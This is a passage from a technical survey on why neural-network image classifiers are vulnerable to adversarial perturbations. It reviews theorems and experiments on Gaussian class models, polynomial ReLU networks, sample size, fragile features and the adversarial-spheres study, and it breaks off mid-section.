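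Whether trained networks stay close to linear in general is an open question. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, scaling every image so that ‖x‖ = √d. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, a perturbation a few units long was enough to change the network's classification. This is roughly the size that the random-weight theory predicts, but the experiment does not show whether the weakness came from the starting weights or from training.

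### The dimpled manifold hypothesis

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a similar picture for real images but give training a more active role. They assume that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface in input space. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each example ends up on the correct side. A classifier score that changes steeply perpendicular to the surface makes this easier, because shallow dents are then enough, but it also puts the boundary very close to every image.

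In the subspace theorem, by contrast, training cannot make the perpendicular gradient steeper. The difference is partly geometric. In their three-dimensional demonstration, Shamir and colleagues placed the data on a plane at height 0.5, which does not pass through the origin. The inputs therefore have a vertical component, and training can change the vertical weights.

To test the idea on images, they approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it. They then restricted attacks to directions along the manifold or perpendicular to it. The table gives the average length of successful perturbations as a multiple of the length for an unrestricted attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The last column gives the length an attack along the manifold would need if the score were locally linear and its gradient were spread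 evenly over all input directions.

| Dataset | Manifold dimensions / input dimensions | Perpendicular attack | Attack along the manifold | Same, with an evenly spread gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

An attack is clearly much easier when it can leave the data manifold. But CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the advantage is larger than a gradient spread evenly across all directions would give, so the measurements are weak evidence that training itself increases the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. Weights left over from random initialization could produce similar results.

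Another of their measurements fits the leftover-weights explanation less well. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. In the linear example, the distance only grows as training continues. So training probably does more to real networks than leave some of their weights unchanged.

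### Photographs near a subspace, and attacks that transfer

Photographs do not lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%, so training produces some gradient in them.

A little variation may correct very little, however. Suppose each unused coordinate in the linear example contains independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let a be the learned weight, q the vector of unused weights, and p = 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))). Gradient flow on the population loss then gives

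da/dt = E[p]

dq/dt = −σ² · E[p(1 − p)] · q

Since p(1 − p) is always less than p, the unused weights shrink by a factor of at most e^(σ²Δ) while the learned weight grows by Δ. With σ = 0.01, the noise vector is as long as the signal, but the unused weights have shrunk by at most 0.14% by the time the learned weight reaches 13.8. Training on unlimited data that vary slightly in every direction can therefore leave a classifier almost as fragile as training on data that do not vary in the unused directions at all. In photographs, the directions with little variance may also carry information about the label, and training would then change the weights in those directions much more.

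A curved set of images could span the whole input space and leave no direction untrained, just as a circle is one-dimensional but spans a plane. Melamed and colleagues leave open which curved manifolds lead to small perpendicular perturbations.

The bigger difficulty is that perturbations often transfer between separately trained networks, but networks with different random starting weights have unrelated unused parts. In the linear example, the perturbation that flips one classifier's label would change another's score by only about 0.01, when flipping the label takes a change of 1. The universal directions in these theorems work across inputs but not across networks. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their own model, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will help explain it. Dense mixtures avoid this difficulty because their direction depends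 on the data rather than on the starting weights.

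## Conditions under which clean training is provably robust

Clean training leaves some weights uncorrected when the inputs barely vary in some directions. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, clean training corrects all the weights and can reach the most robust classifier possible. One can work this out exactly for two Gaussian classes with equal noise.

### Two Gaussian classes with equal noise

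Suppose the input is x = yμ + ξ, where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For a linear classifier with weights w, the score on the correct side, y⟨w, x⟩, has mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can lower it by ε‖w‖. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, then

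clean accuracy = Φ(⟨w, μ⟩ / (σ‖w‖))

robust accuracy = Φ((⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖ − ε) / σ)

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy both depend on w only through ⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖, which is largest when w points along μ. This classifier therefore maximises both, with clean accuracy Φ(‖μ‖/σ) and robust accuracy Φ((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ). For ‖μ‖ = 3, σ = 1 and ε = 1, these are 99.9% and 97.7%.

Even a nonlinear classifier cannot have accuracy above Φ((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ) under attacks of size ε. An attacker can move every input by ε towards the mean of the other class, which leaves two Gaussian classes with means ‖μ‖ − ε from the origin. The best classifier for those shifted classes has exactly this accuracy.

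Gradient descent on unlimited data finds this classifier. Because the classes overlap, the population logistic loss has a unique best score of 2⟨μ, x⟩/σ² at every input x. The loss is convex for linear classifiers, so gradient descent with small enough steps converges to w = 2μ/σ² from any starting point. When σ = 1, a perturbation of size 1 moves an input by only one standard deviation, so the population loss still includes plenty of clean examples around the perturbed input.

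These formulas do not depend on the dimension. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical input would have length 55, but a perturbation of length 3 would still reduce robust accuracy to 50%, and no classifier could achieve higher robust accuracy against it. A small ratio of perturbation length to input length is therefore not evidence against the training algorithm.

Equal noise in every coordinate does not guarantee robustness in ℓ∞. Suppose σ = 1, the first coordinate of μ is 3, and the other 100 are each 0.3. The best clean classifier again has weights proportional to μ and is 99.999% accurate. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.5 more than cancels the signal in all 100 weak coordinates, and this classifier's robust accuracy falls to 64%. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has clean accuracy of 99.9% and robust accuracy of 99.4%.

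### Two Gaussian classes with unequal noise

In ℓ2, unequal noise is enough to make the best clean classifier fragile. Suppose there are two coordinates, with class means ±(3, 0.3) and standard deviations (1, 0.05). The second coordinate's mean is much smaller, but it is six times the standard deviation, compared with three times for the first. The best clean classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are proportional to (3, 120).

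| Weights proportional to | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 120), the best for clean accuracy | all but about 1 in 10¹¹ | practically 0% |
| (1, 0), the first coordinate only | 99.87% | 97.7% |
| (1, 0.31), the best for robust accuracy | 99.90% | 98.0% |

A perturbation of length 1 along the second coordinate is a shift of 20 standard deviations. It moves the input far outside the clean data and, because the weight is 120, causes a large change in the score. A perturbation of about 0.375 is enough to change a typical input's label.

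The population logistic loss again has a single minimum, at weights (6, 240), so any algorithm that minimises it, not just gradient descent, will learn a fragile classifier. The most robust classifier misclassifies about one clean input in 1,000, so robustness requires giving up a little clean accuracy.

Under gradient descent, the classifier loses robustness slowly. Starting from zero, the first step moves the weights in the direction (3, 0.3), which gives a robust accuracy of 97.9%. The second weight then grows slowly because its coordinate is small and the first coordinate already classifies nearly every input correctly. By a rough calculation with steps of size 0.5, robust accuracy is about 97% after 20,000 steps, about 50% after 200,000, and about 1% after two million.

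Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, a routine way to standardise inputs, removes this delay. After one step of gradient descent on the standardised inputs, the equivalent weights on the original inputs are proportional to (1, 10.8), and robust accuracy is already below 0.01%.

### A different activation function for clustered data

On clustered inputs, gradient descent on an ordinary ReLU network averages the cluster centres, even though a much more robust network exists. In 2024, Min and Vidal proposed to prevent this by changing the activation function. Their polynomial ReLU network is

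f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · ReLU(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)^p / ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1)

The network is an ordinary ReLU network when p = 1. For an input of length 1, each hidden neuron's output is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. When p > 1, a neuron therefore responds weakly to inputs poorly aligned with its weights.

The exponent changes which directions the neurons learn. While the weights are still tiny, each cluster centre that activates a neuron of its own class pulls the neuron's direction towards itself with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1) of the angle between them. Suppose the cosine is twice as large for centre A as for centre B:

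- With p = 1, both centres pull equally hard. B catches up, and the neuron approaches their average.
- With p = 2, A pulls twice as hard, which keeps the ratio of the cosines at two.
- With p = 3, A pulls four times as hard. Its lead grows until the neuron points almost entirely at A.

The exponent also does the work of a threshold. In the running example of 100 perpendicular centres of length 100, an ordinary ReLU network with one neuron per centre and no thresholds has a radius of only 14, because an attacker can activate all 50 opposing neurons slightly. Raising the outputs to a power makes slight activations nearly worthless. The shortest successful attack through m opposing neurons has length

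100 · √(C/(1 + C)), where C = m^(1−2/p)

For p = 1 and m = 50, this radius is 14. For p = 2, it is 71 for every m, so spreading the attack over many neurons does not help the attacker. For p = 3, it is 71 through one neuron and 89 through all 50, so the attacker does best to target a single cluster. Since 71 is also the best possible radius, a network of this form can reach it without thresholds.

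Min and Vidal proved in 2024 that this one-neuron-per-centre network is robust for p ≥ 2 when the dimension is high or the noise is small. They also analysed the early phase of training on a simplified dataset that contains only the centres. With p = 1, a neuron close to the average of its class stays close to it, whereas with p ≥ 3, a neuron that starts some distance from the average does not get closer. They conjectured, but did not prove, that training on noisy samples ends near the robust network for p from 3 up to some limit. If p is too large, nearly all outputs and gradients vanish and training stalls.

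They also tried the activation on real images. Networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones became more robust to ℓ∞ attacks as p increased, with slightly better clean accuracy than the ordinary ReLU network. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Polynomial ReLU networks showed similar gains on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, when trained on features from a pre-trained ResNet152 with the 256 classes grouped into ten.

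### A proof for the whole of training

In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the conjecture for p > 2 under additional assumptions. GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model, which here means the cluster model with perpendicular centres of equal length.

If half the clusters in the running example are positive, perturbations of length 71 make every classifier wrong on at least half the inputs. The classifier with the best possible clean accuracy comes close to this limit on robustness. It compares the sum of exp(⟨μⱼ, x⟩/σ²) over the positive centres with the same sum over the negative centres. The largest term dominates, so in practice the classifier picks the label of the nearest centre. For σ = 1, it provably keeps at least 99% accuracy under perturbations of length 58.

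The same classifier is therefore best for both clean and robust accuracy on this data, unlike in the example with unequal noise. If a trained network is fragile here, the cause must lie in the network or its training.

The main theorem concerns a two-layer polynomial ReLU network trained only on clean examples, by gradient flow with a squared loss. The network learns every centre separately and withstands perturbations up to nearly the best possible radius. The shortfall is at most of order σ^(2/p) times the length of a centre, up to logarithmic factors, where σ is also the ratio of the noise vector's length to the length of a centre.

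In an experiment with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, robustness depended heavily on the activation. With p = 3, gradient descent found a nearly optimal robust classifier. An ordinary ReLU network and logistic regression were both fragile. Increasing the ReLU network's depth to four layers or switching to the tanh activation did not make it robust.

The theorem's conditions are demanding:

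- **Noise.** σ must be sufficiently small, so the theorem does not cover the running example with σ = 1.
- **Size of the starting weights.** They must be of order σ^(8k) for k clusters. With σ = 0.1 and k = 100 this is 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far below the smallest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent.
- **Starting directions.** Every centre needs a neuron that starts clearly closer to it than to any other centre of its class. Random directions give each centre a nearest neuron if the network is wide enough, but not by the margin the proof requires.
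- **Training time.** The guarantee holds during a window of time after the network has fitted the data, and does not cover training that goes on forever.

In the reported experiments, training from random starting directions still reached the robust classifier. But small starting weights matter in practice, as they do when inputs are confined to a subspace.

The number of examples per cluster must lie between about 1/σ² and exp(1/σ²), or between about 100 and 10⁴³ when σ = 0.1. The theorem therefore covers unlimited data only in the weaker sense, where the sample grows as the noise shrinks.

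### Labels that name the cluster

Changing the labels can also make clean training robust, even with ordinary ReLUs. Li and colleagues train a network with k outputs to predict which of k clusters an input came from. Each output sums a few hidden neurons of its own, without thresholds, and a softmax converts the outputs into probabilities. To recover the original two-class label, they compare the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative ones.

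With two-class labels, training moves the weights of an "animal" neuron towards both dog and bird examples. If each cluster has its own label, training moves the weights of a "dog" neuron towards dog examples and away from bird examples. A network trained on 100 clusters initially gives each cluster a probability of about 0.01, so each dog example that activates the neuron pulls its weights closer with a strength of 0.99, and each other example that activates it pushes them away with a strength of 0.01.

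The theorem shows that training aligns each neuron with the centre of its own cluster. The resulting two-class classifier has nearly perfect clean and robust accuracy, the latter up to a radius of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant. The softmax serves the same purpose as thresholds because it exponentiates the outputs, so small increases in the outputs for many opposing clusters have little effect. In the running example, once the correct output is 10 and the others are near zero, the best attack targets a single opposing cluster and needs a perturbation of length 71.

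The robustness comes from how gradient descent fits the finer labels, not from the labels alone, since Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that fits the same labels. They build it by adding the sum of all the centres in the same class to each neuron's own centre. The robustness theorem requires the same very high dimensions as their result on feature averaging, but finer labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

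### When a robust classifier exists at all

All these results assume that a robust classifier exists for the data. Pal, Sulam and Vidal give general conditions for this in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They scale the inputs to fit inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, with the data away from its edge, and call a classifier robust if its error under perturbations of length ε is at most δ.

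Their first theorem gives a necessary condition for a robust classifier to exist. At least one class must have a fraction of at least 1 − δ of its inputs in a set with volume at most C · e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. An input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside its region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.7 becomes about 0.06 after scaling, so the safe inputs can occupy at most about 10⁻⁸⁴ of the region's volume.

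The second theorem requires the classes to be separated as well as concentrated, because two classes could concentrate on the same small set. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs may lie within 2ε of another class's set. Under these conditions, there is a classifier with robust error of at most δ + γ. It predicts class k everywhere within ε of Sₖ, except where the regions for different classes overlap.

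The sets do not have to be far apart everywhere. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, the classes occupy two thin slabs that cross at right angles inside a cube with side length 2. Only inputs near the crossing are at risk, so the robust error is at most about 2ε, or 10% for ε = 0.05.

This explains how natural images could be an exception to the results on evenly spread inputs, for which high-dimensional geometry makes every classifier fragile. But the theorems do not provide a training algorithm.

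### Which conditions one could check

The outcome of clean training depends on the data, the network, the labels and the norm together:

| Data | Network | Labels | Norm | Outcome of clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes, equal noise | Linear | Two classes | ℓ2 | As robust as possible |
| Same | Linear | Two classes | ℓ∞ | Can be fragile if the mean has many weak coordinates |
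| Two Gaussian classes, unequal noise | Linear | Two classes | ℓ2 | Can be fragile, as can the best clean classifier |
| Perpendicular clusters | Two-layer ReLU | Two classes | ℓ2 | Fragile when there are many clusters |
| Perpendicular clusters, small noise | Two-layer polynomial ReLU, p > 2 | Two classes | ℓ2 | Nearly as robust as possible |
| Perpendicular clusters | Two-layer ReLU, one output per cluster | Clusters | ℓ2 | Within a constant factor of the best radius |

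Practitioners choose the activation function and the starting weights, so they can easily control those conditions. Changing the labels is harder because someone has to identify the subclasses first.

The angles between clusters are easy to measure once the subclasses are known. After subtracting the average MNIST image, Min and Vidal found that images of the same digit tend to have a large positive correlation, while images of different digits tend to have a small or negative one. This roughly matches the assumption of perpendicular clusters. One could also compare each class's mean with its noise along every direction, to find any directions like the second coordinate in the unequal-noise example.

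Checking the conditions of Pal and colleagues directly is much harder, because it means finding the sets on which each class concentrates. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) offers a starting point, since it describes methods that estimate a dataset's intrinsic robustness from its concentration. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the unknown sets with ellipsoids around Gaussian classes, whose means and covariances can be estimated from data.

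They also give a formula for a radius within which their classifier's prediction cannot change. For an input at the centre of its class, the formula gives 3 in the equal-noise example and 0.375 in the unequal one, the exact distance to the boundary in each case. Their sufficient condition for a robust classifier to exist is less precise. It divides the perturbation size by the smallest standard deviation in any direction, so in the unequal-noise example it is not met at ε = 1, although a classifier with 98.0% robust accuracy exists.

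Photographs are not Gaussian, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues apply the method to the features of a pre-trained image encoder. They prove that the guarantee weakens only gradually if the features are approximately a Gaussian mixture. To turn a radius in feature space into one for the original image, they need a bound on how much the encoder can magnify a small change. If the encoder can greatly magnify small changes, the guaranteed radius for the image will be tiny even when the features form perfect clusters.

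## Theorems on sample size and on useful but fragile features

For two Gaussian classes with equal noise, gradient descent on unlimited clean data converges to the most robust classifier in ℓ2. A small sample from the same kind of data can produce a classifier that is accurate but fragile in ℓ∞. This contrast is the strongest theoretical argument for attributing fragility to a shortage of data.

### One example for accuracy, √d for robustness

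Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study inputs of the form x = yθ + ξ. The mean vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates typically have magnitude about 1. The noise ξ has a standard deviation σ of up to order d^(1/4) in each coordinate. Their linear classifier has weights ŵ equal to the average of y·x over n training examples. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent takes its first step in the direction of ŵ.

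The weights equal θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate. On a fresh input, the signal contributes about d to the score, while the noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel. A single training example is therefore enough for 99% clean accuracy.

An ℓ∞ attacker chooses the signs, so nothing cancels. The attack lowers the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of ŵ, and with few examples this norm is mostly noise, about 0.8 · dσ/√n. Keeping the loss of score below d takes more than about 0.64 · ε²σ² examples, which is of order ε²√d for the largest permitted noise. With d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1, typical results are:

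| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | practically 0% |
| 2 | over 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | about 57% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that order ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy when ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. They also prove that with fewer than order ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, the same as guessing.

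In the proof of the lower bound, θ is drawn at random and the learner sees n examples. Given those examples, a new positive input is centred on some vector z and a new negative input on −z. If every entry of z is at most ε in absolute value, the attacker can shift both centres to zero. The two classes then have the same distribution given the training data, so no classifier learned from that data can tell them apart.

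The lower bound is weak for problems of ordinary size. In the example above, the largest entry of z is already about 0.8 with a single training example. This exceeds 0.5, so the theorem does not rule out a better algorithm that learns a robust classifier from one example. Even with a million dimensions and σ = 16, it rules out robust learning only from training sets of one or two examples.

In this model, enough clean data produce a robust classifier without adversarial training. The average of y·x approaches θ, which is the best direction for clean accuracy and is also robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/4.

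### Binary inputs need a threshold

Schmidt and colleagues also give a model in which the way to achieve robustness depends on the network. Each input coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with yθⱼ with probability 1/2 + τ, where the label y and each θⱼ are also +1 or −1. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, the linear classifier with weights θ is practically perfect on clean inputs. Its average score is 2τd, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the score by εd, so a perturbation of 2τ = 0.2 can flip a typical prediction. No linear classifier is robust to perturbations larger than 3τ.

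Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before the linear step undoes every perturbation smaller than 1. A classifier with this rounding step reaches 99% robust accuracy after training on a single example. But rounding leaves clean inputs unchanged, so the classifiers with and without it have the same population loss, and even unlimited clean data don't favor the robust one.

MNIST digits are nearly black and white. Adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST examples that networks needed to become robust, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

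### What extra data do for real networks

Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It fitted even the perturbed training images, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. A shortage of data therefore limits adversarial training, but it is a poor explanation for the 0% robust accuracy of networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, because adversarial training reaches 47% with the same images.

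The extra data do not need labels. In the Gaussian model, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) trains a first classifier on a small labelled set, uses it to label a larger unlabelled set, and averages y·x again with these guessed labels. Wrong guesses shrink the signal without changing its direction, and the noise averages out. The guarantee needs 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the corresponding guarantee for labelled ones, a factor that does not grow with the dimension. If only a share α of the unlabelled data is relevant, the number of relevant examples required grows by a factor of 1/α. Two other 2019 papers, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reached similar conclusions.

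Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. The attacks change each colour value by up to 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0% |
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training, without the extra images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial, with the extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |

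An elevenfold increase in data improved adversarial training, but clean training still produced classifiers with no robustness. This is strong evidence that a shortage of data alone does not explain the problem, although 550,000 images, most of them with guessed labels, are still far from unlimited.

### When more data do not help

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) show in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that more data can reduce the clean accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers. In one of their models, each position s on a line has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The boundary's height can vary with s, and it stays at zero where there are no training examples. If the attack size ε exceeds 2μ, adversarial training moves the boundary so far from each training example that it misclassifies the opposite point at that position. Each newly observed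 position therefore adds one error on clean data, and clean accuracy falls from nearly 100% towards 50%.

Such attacks are larger than the distance between the classes, so no classifier could resist them. The result is a warning about adversarial training with too large an ε, and does not explain why clean training fails to produce robust classifiers when ε is small.

For Gaussian classes with a linear loss, Min and colleagues also state that clean loss can fall, rise and fall again as the amount of data grows, when ε is slightly below the signal in each coordinate. Their proof uses a formula that gives a weight the wrong sign when its coordinate's estimated signal is smaller than ε. Setting that weight to zero gives a lower adversarial loss. With this correction, the temporary rise disappears, and more data eventually increase clean loss only if ε exceeds the true signal. Their simulations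 with a different loss do show a temporary rise.

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that fitting clean data exactly can reduce robustness. In noiseless linear regression with fewer examples than dimensions, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Part of this vector is perpendicular to the true weights, and an attacker can exploit that part without changing the correct output. An ℓ2 penalty shrinks the perpendicular part faster than it damages the useful part. With twice as many dimensions as examples and an attack size of ε = 0.4, the paper's formula gives a robust squared error of 0.77 for the exact fit and 0.75 for the best penalty.

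More data would remove this problem too, because the exact fit recovers the true weights once there are at least as many examples as dimensions. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) adds that such results do not rule out other, more robust ways of fitting the data exactly.

### Accuracy that depends on fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a model in which neither a shortage of data nor the training algorithm causes the lack of robustness. The first coordinate of an input equals the label y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. The constant η is small, of order 1/√d, so each of these coordinates is almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label very well.

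With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak coordinate from ηy to −ηy. The weak coordinates then look exactly as they would for the opposite class:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak coordinates | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best possible for clean accuracy | 99.95% | 0.5% |
| First coordinate only | 95% | 95% |

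Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict affects every classifier, linear or not. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy against perturbations of size 2η is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The bound follows from comparing attacked inputs with clean ones. When a positive input has first coordinate +1, the attack makes its weak coordinates point to the negative class, so it looks exactly like a clean negative input with a misleading first coordinate. Such inputs make up a share 1 − p of the clean data, so a classifier with a clean error of at most δ can misclassify at most a fraction δ/(1 − p) of them. It labels the attacked inputs correctly only when it makes these errors. Since a share p of the attacked inputs look like this, they contribute at most δ · p/(1 − p) to robust accuracy.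 The remaining attacked inputs cannot raise the total above this bound.

The first premise of the case against gradient descent fails here, because no robust classifier matches the clean accuracy of the most accurate classifier. As in the example with unequal noise, the single minimum of the population logistic loss is a fragile classifier, the one in the middle row, with weights of 2.94 for the first coordinate and 0.06 for each of the others. Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a support vector machine, which uses a different loss. They also show that minimising the adversarial loss instead gives clean and robust accuracy of p for any ε below 1.

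"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also reports evidence of a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy in real networks. With few training images, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grows, adversarially trained networks become less accurate on clean images than networks trained only on clean data. We would expect this gap if clean training gains accuracy from fragile features, but it could also come from limitations of adversarial training or of the networks.

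Human vision is the usual counterexample, since people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. They add that a trained network might still rely on such features even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

### Features that are useful but redundant

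Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that clean training can do exactly this. They divide each image into P patches. Each class j has a robust feature uⱼ and a fragile feature vⱼ, and all these features are perpendicular directions of length 1. A patch in an image of class y has one of two forms:

αu_y + noise, or βv_y + noise

The strength α of a robust feature is much larger than the strength β of a fragile one, but fragile patches are so common that the sum of β³ over them is much larger than the sum of α³ over the robust patches. In a photograph of a cat, an ear might fill one robust patch, while faint fur texture appears in many fragile ones. The attacker can change each value by about β, which is enough to replace a fragile feature with one from another class but too little to hide a robust feature.

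Li and Li show that a network can bring the clean loss close to zero whether its weights contain only the robust features or only the fragile ones. Only the first kind of network is robust, so in this setting a robust network exists with essentially the same clean accuracy as a non-robust one.

Their network applies the same hidden neurons to every patch and adds up the results. The activation function is a smoothed ReLU, which grows like z³ for small inputs and like z for larger ones. Early in training, let A be the amount of the robust feature in a neuron's weights and B the amount of the fragile one. They grow at rates proportional to

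A² · (sum of α³ over the robust patches)

B² · (sum of β³ over the fragile patches)

In the simulation, each image has one robust patch with α = 2 and 15 fragile patches with β = 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. If A and B both start at 0.01, then at these rates A has reached only about 0.02 when B reaches 1. The network then classifies the clean data correctly, the gradient becomes small, and the robust feature stops growing before the network has learned it.

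Li and Li's main theorem is that a network trained on a number of clean examples polynomial in d has clean accuracy close to 100% and robust accuracy close to zero. The perturbation that fools the network depends only on the features, so it would also fool separately trained networks. To explain the mechanism, Li and Li remove the noise and use the exact population loss, so a shortage of data cannot cause the lack of robustness.

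The result depends on which of the two sums is larger. With α = 2.6 instead of 2, the first sum would be 17.6, and the robust feature would grow faster. A steeper activation that starts like z⁵ would change the sums to 32 and 15, which also favours the robust feature. Min and Vidal found a similar benefit from steeper activations on clustered data.

Adversarial training begins the same way, and in the simulation robust accuracy stays at zero for about 150 passes through the data. By then the fragile features are large enough for the attack to erase them from the training examples, so they stop growing. The attack can only weaken the robust features, which continue to grow until they dominate. Li and Li prove that robust accuracy then approaches 100%. Using modified image sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, they also found that networks trained on clean MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images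 learned mainly fragile features, while adversarial training strengthened the robust ones.

### Two questions that separate the explanations

Fragile features that predict the label are compatible with all three explanations. Distinguishing the explanations requires knowing whether a robust classifier with the same clean accuracy exists and, if so, whether clean training approaches it as the sample grows.

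| Data model | Does an equally accurate robust classifier exist? | Does clean training approach it with more data? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes of Schmidt and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Weak coordinates of Tsipras and colleagues | No | Not applicable |
| Patches of Li and Li | Yes, nearly | No |
| Sparse inputs of Allen-Zhu and Li | Yes, nearly | No |

The cause of non-robustness is a shortage of data in the first row and the usefulness of the fragile features in the second. The last two rows are cases of implicit bias in the broad sense, which includes any preference that comes from the training objective.

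"Equally accurate" needs a tolerance. If p is 0.999 instead of 0.95 in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with d and η as before, the best clean classifier is 99.995% accurate and has at most 5% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 99.9% clean accuracy and 99.9% robust accuracy. With no tolerance, the features would still count as the cause of the non-robustness, even though giving up less than 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy would make the classifier almost completely robust.

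In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Carmon and colleagues, clean training stayed at 0% robust accuracy with eleven times as many images, which partly answers whether more data would make it robust. It is much less clear whether an equally accurate robust classifier exists. Their best robust network was 6.7 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the network from clean training, but 4.8 points more accurate than TRADES without the extra images, so a shortage of data may explain at least part of the apparent loss of accuracy.

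## Controlled experiments on data, labels and optimisers

With artificial data, experimenters can draw new examples for every training step, and they know which classifier is best. Collections of photographs, by contrast, are finite, and nobody has constructed a perfectly accurate and robust classifier for photographs.

### Two spheres and 50 million examples

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018, first titled "Adversarial Spheres"), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and every input lies exactly on one of them.

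Their first network was a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units. They trained it with Adam for a million steps, using 50 new examples at each step, or 50 million in total. It then classified 20 million fresh inputs without error.

Gilmer and colleagues still found errors by moving inputs along their own sphere, which cannot change the correct label. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The distance to the nearest error levelled off at about 0.18 during training, although the loss on fresh inputs fell below 10⁻⁹.

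These errors are clean inputs, so the population loss includes them, but they are so rare that even 50 million random examples contain hardly any.

The distance of 0.18 is not a robust radius, because an attacker who may leave the sphere can fool any classifier on at least half of the inputs with perturbations of just over 0.15, half the gap between the spheres. Surprisingly, a network with no measurable error rate still makes errors on the spheres, and most inputs are close to one of these errors.

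### How 500 wrong coefficients can give the right answer

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. After a rotation of the input, this network computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + ... + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

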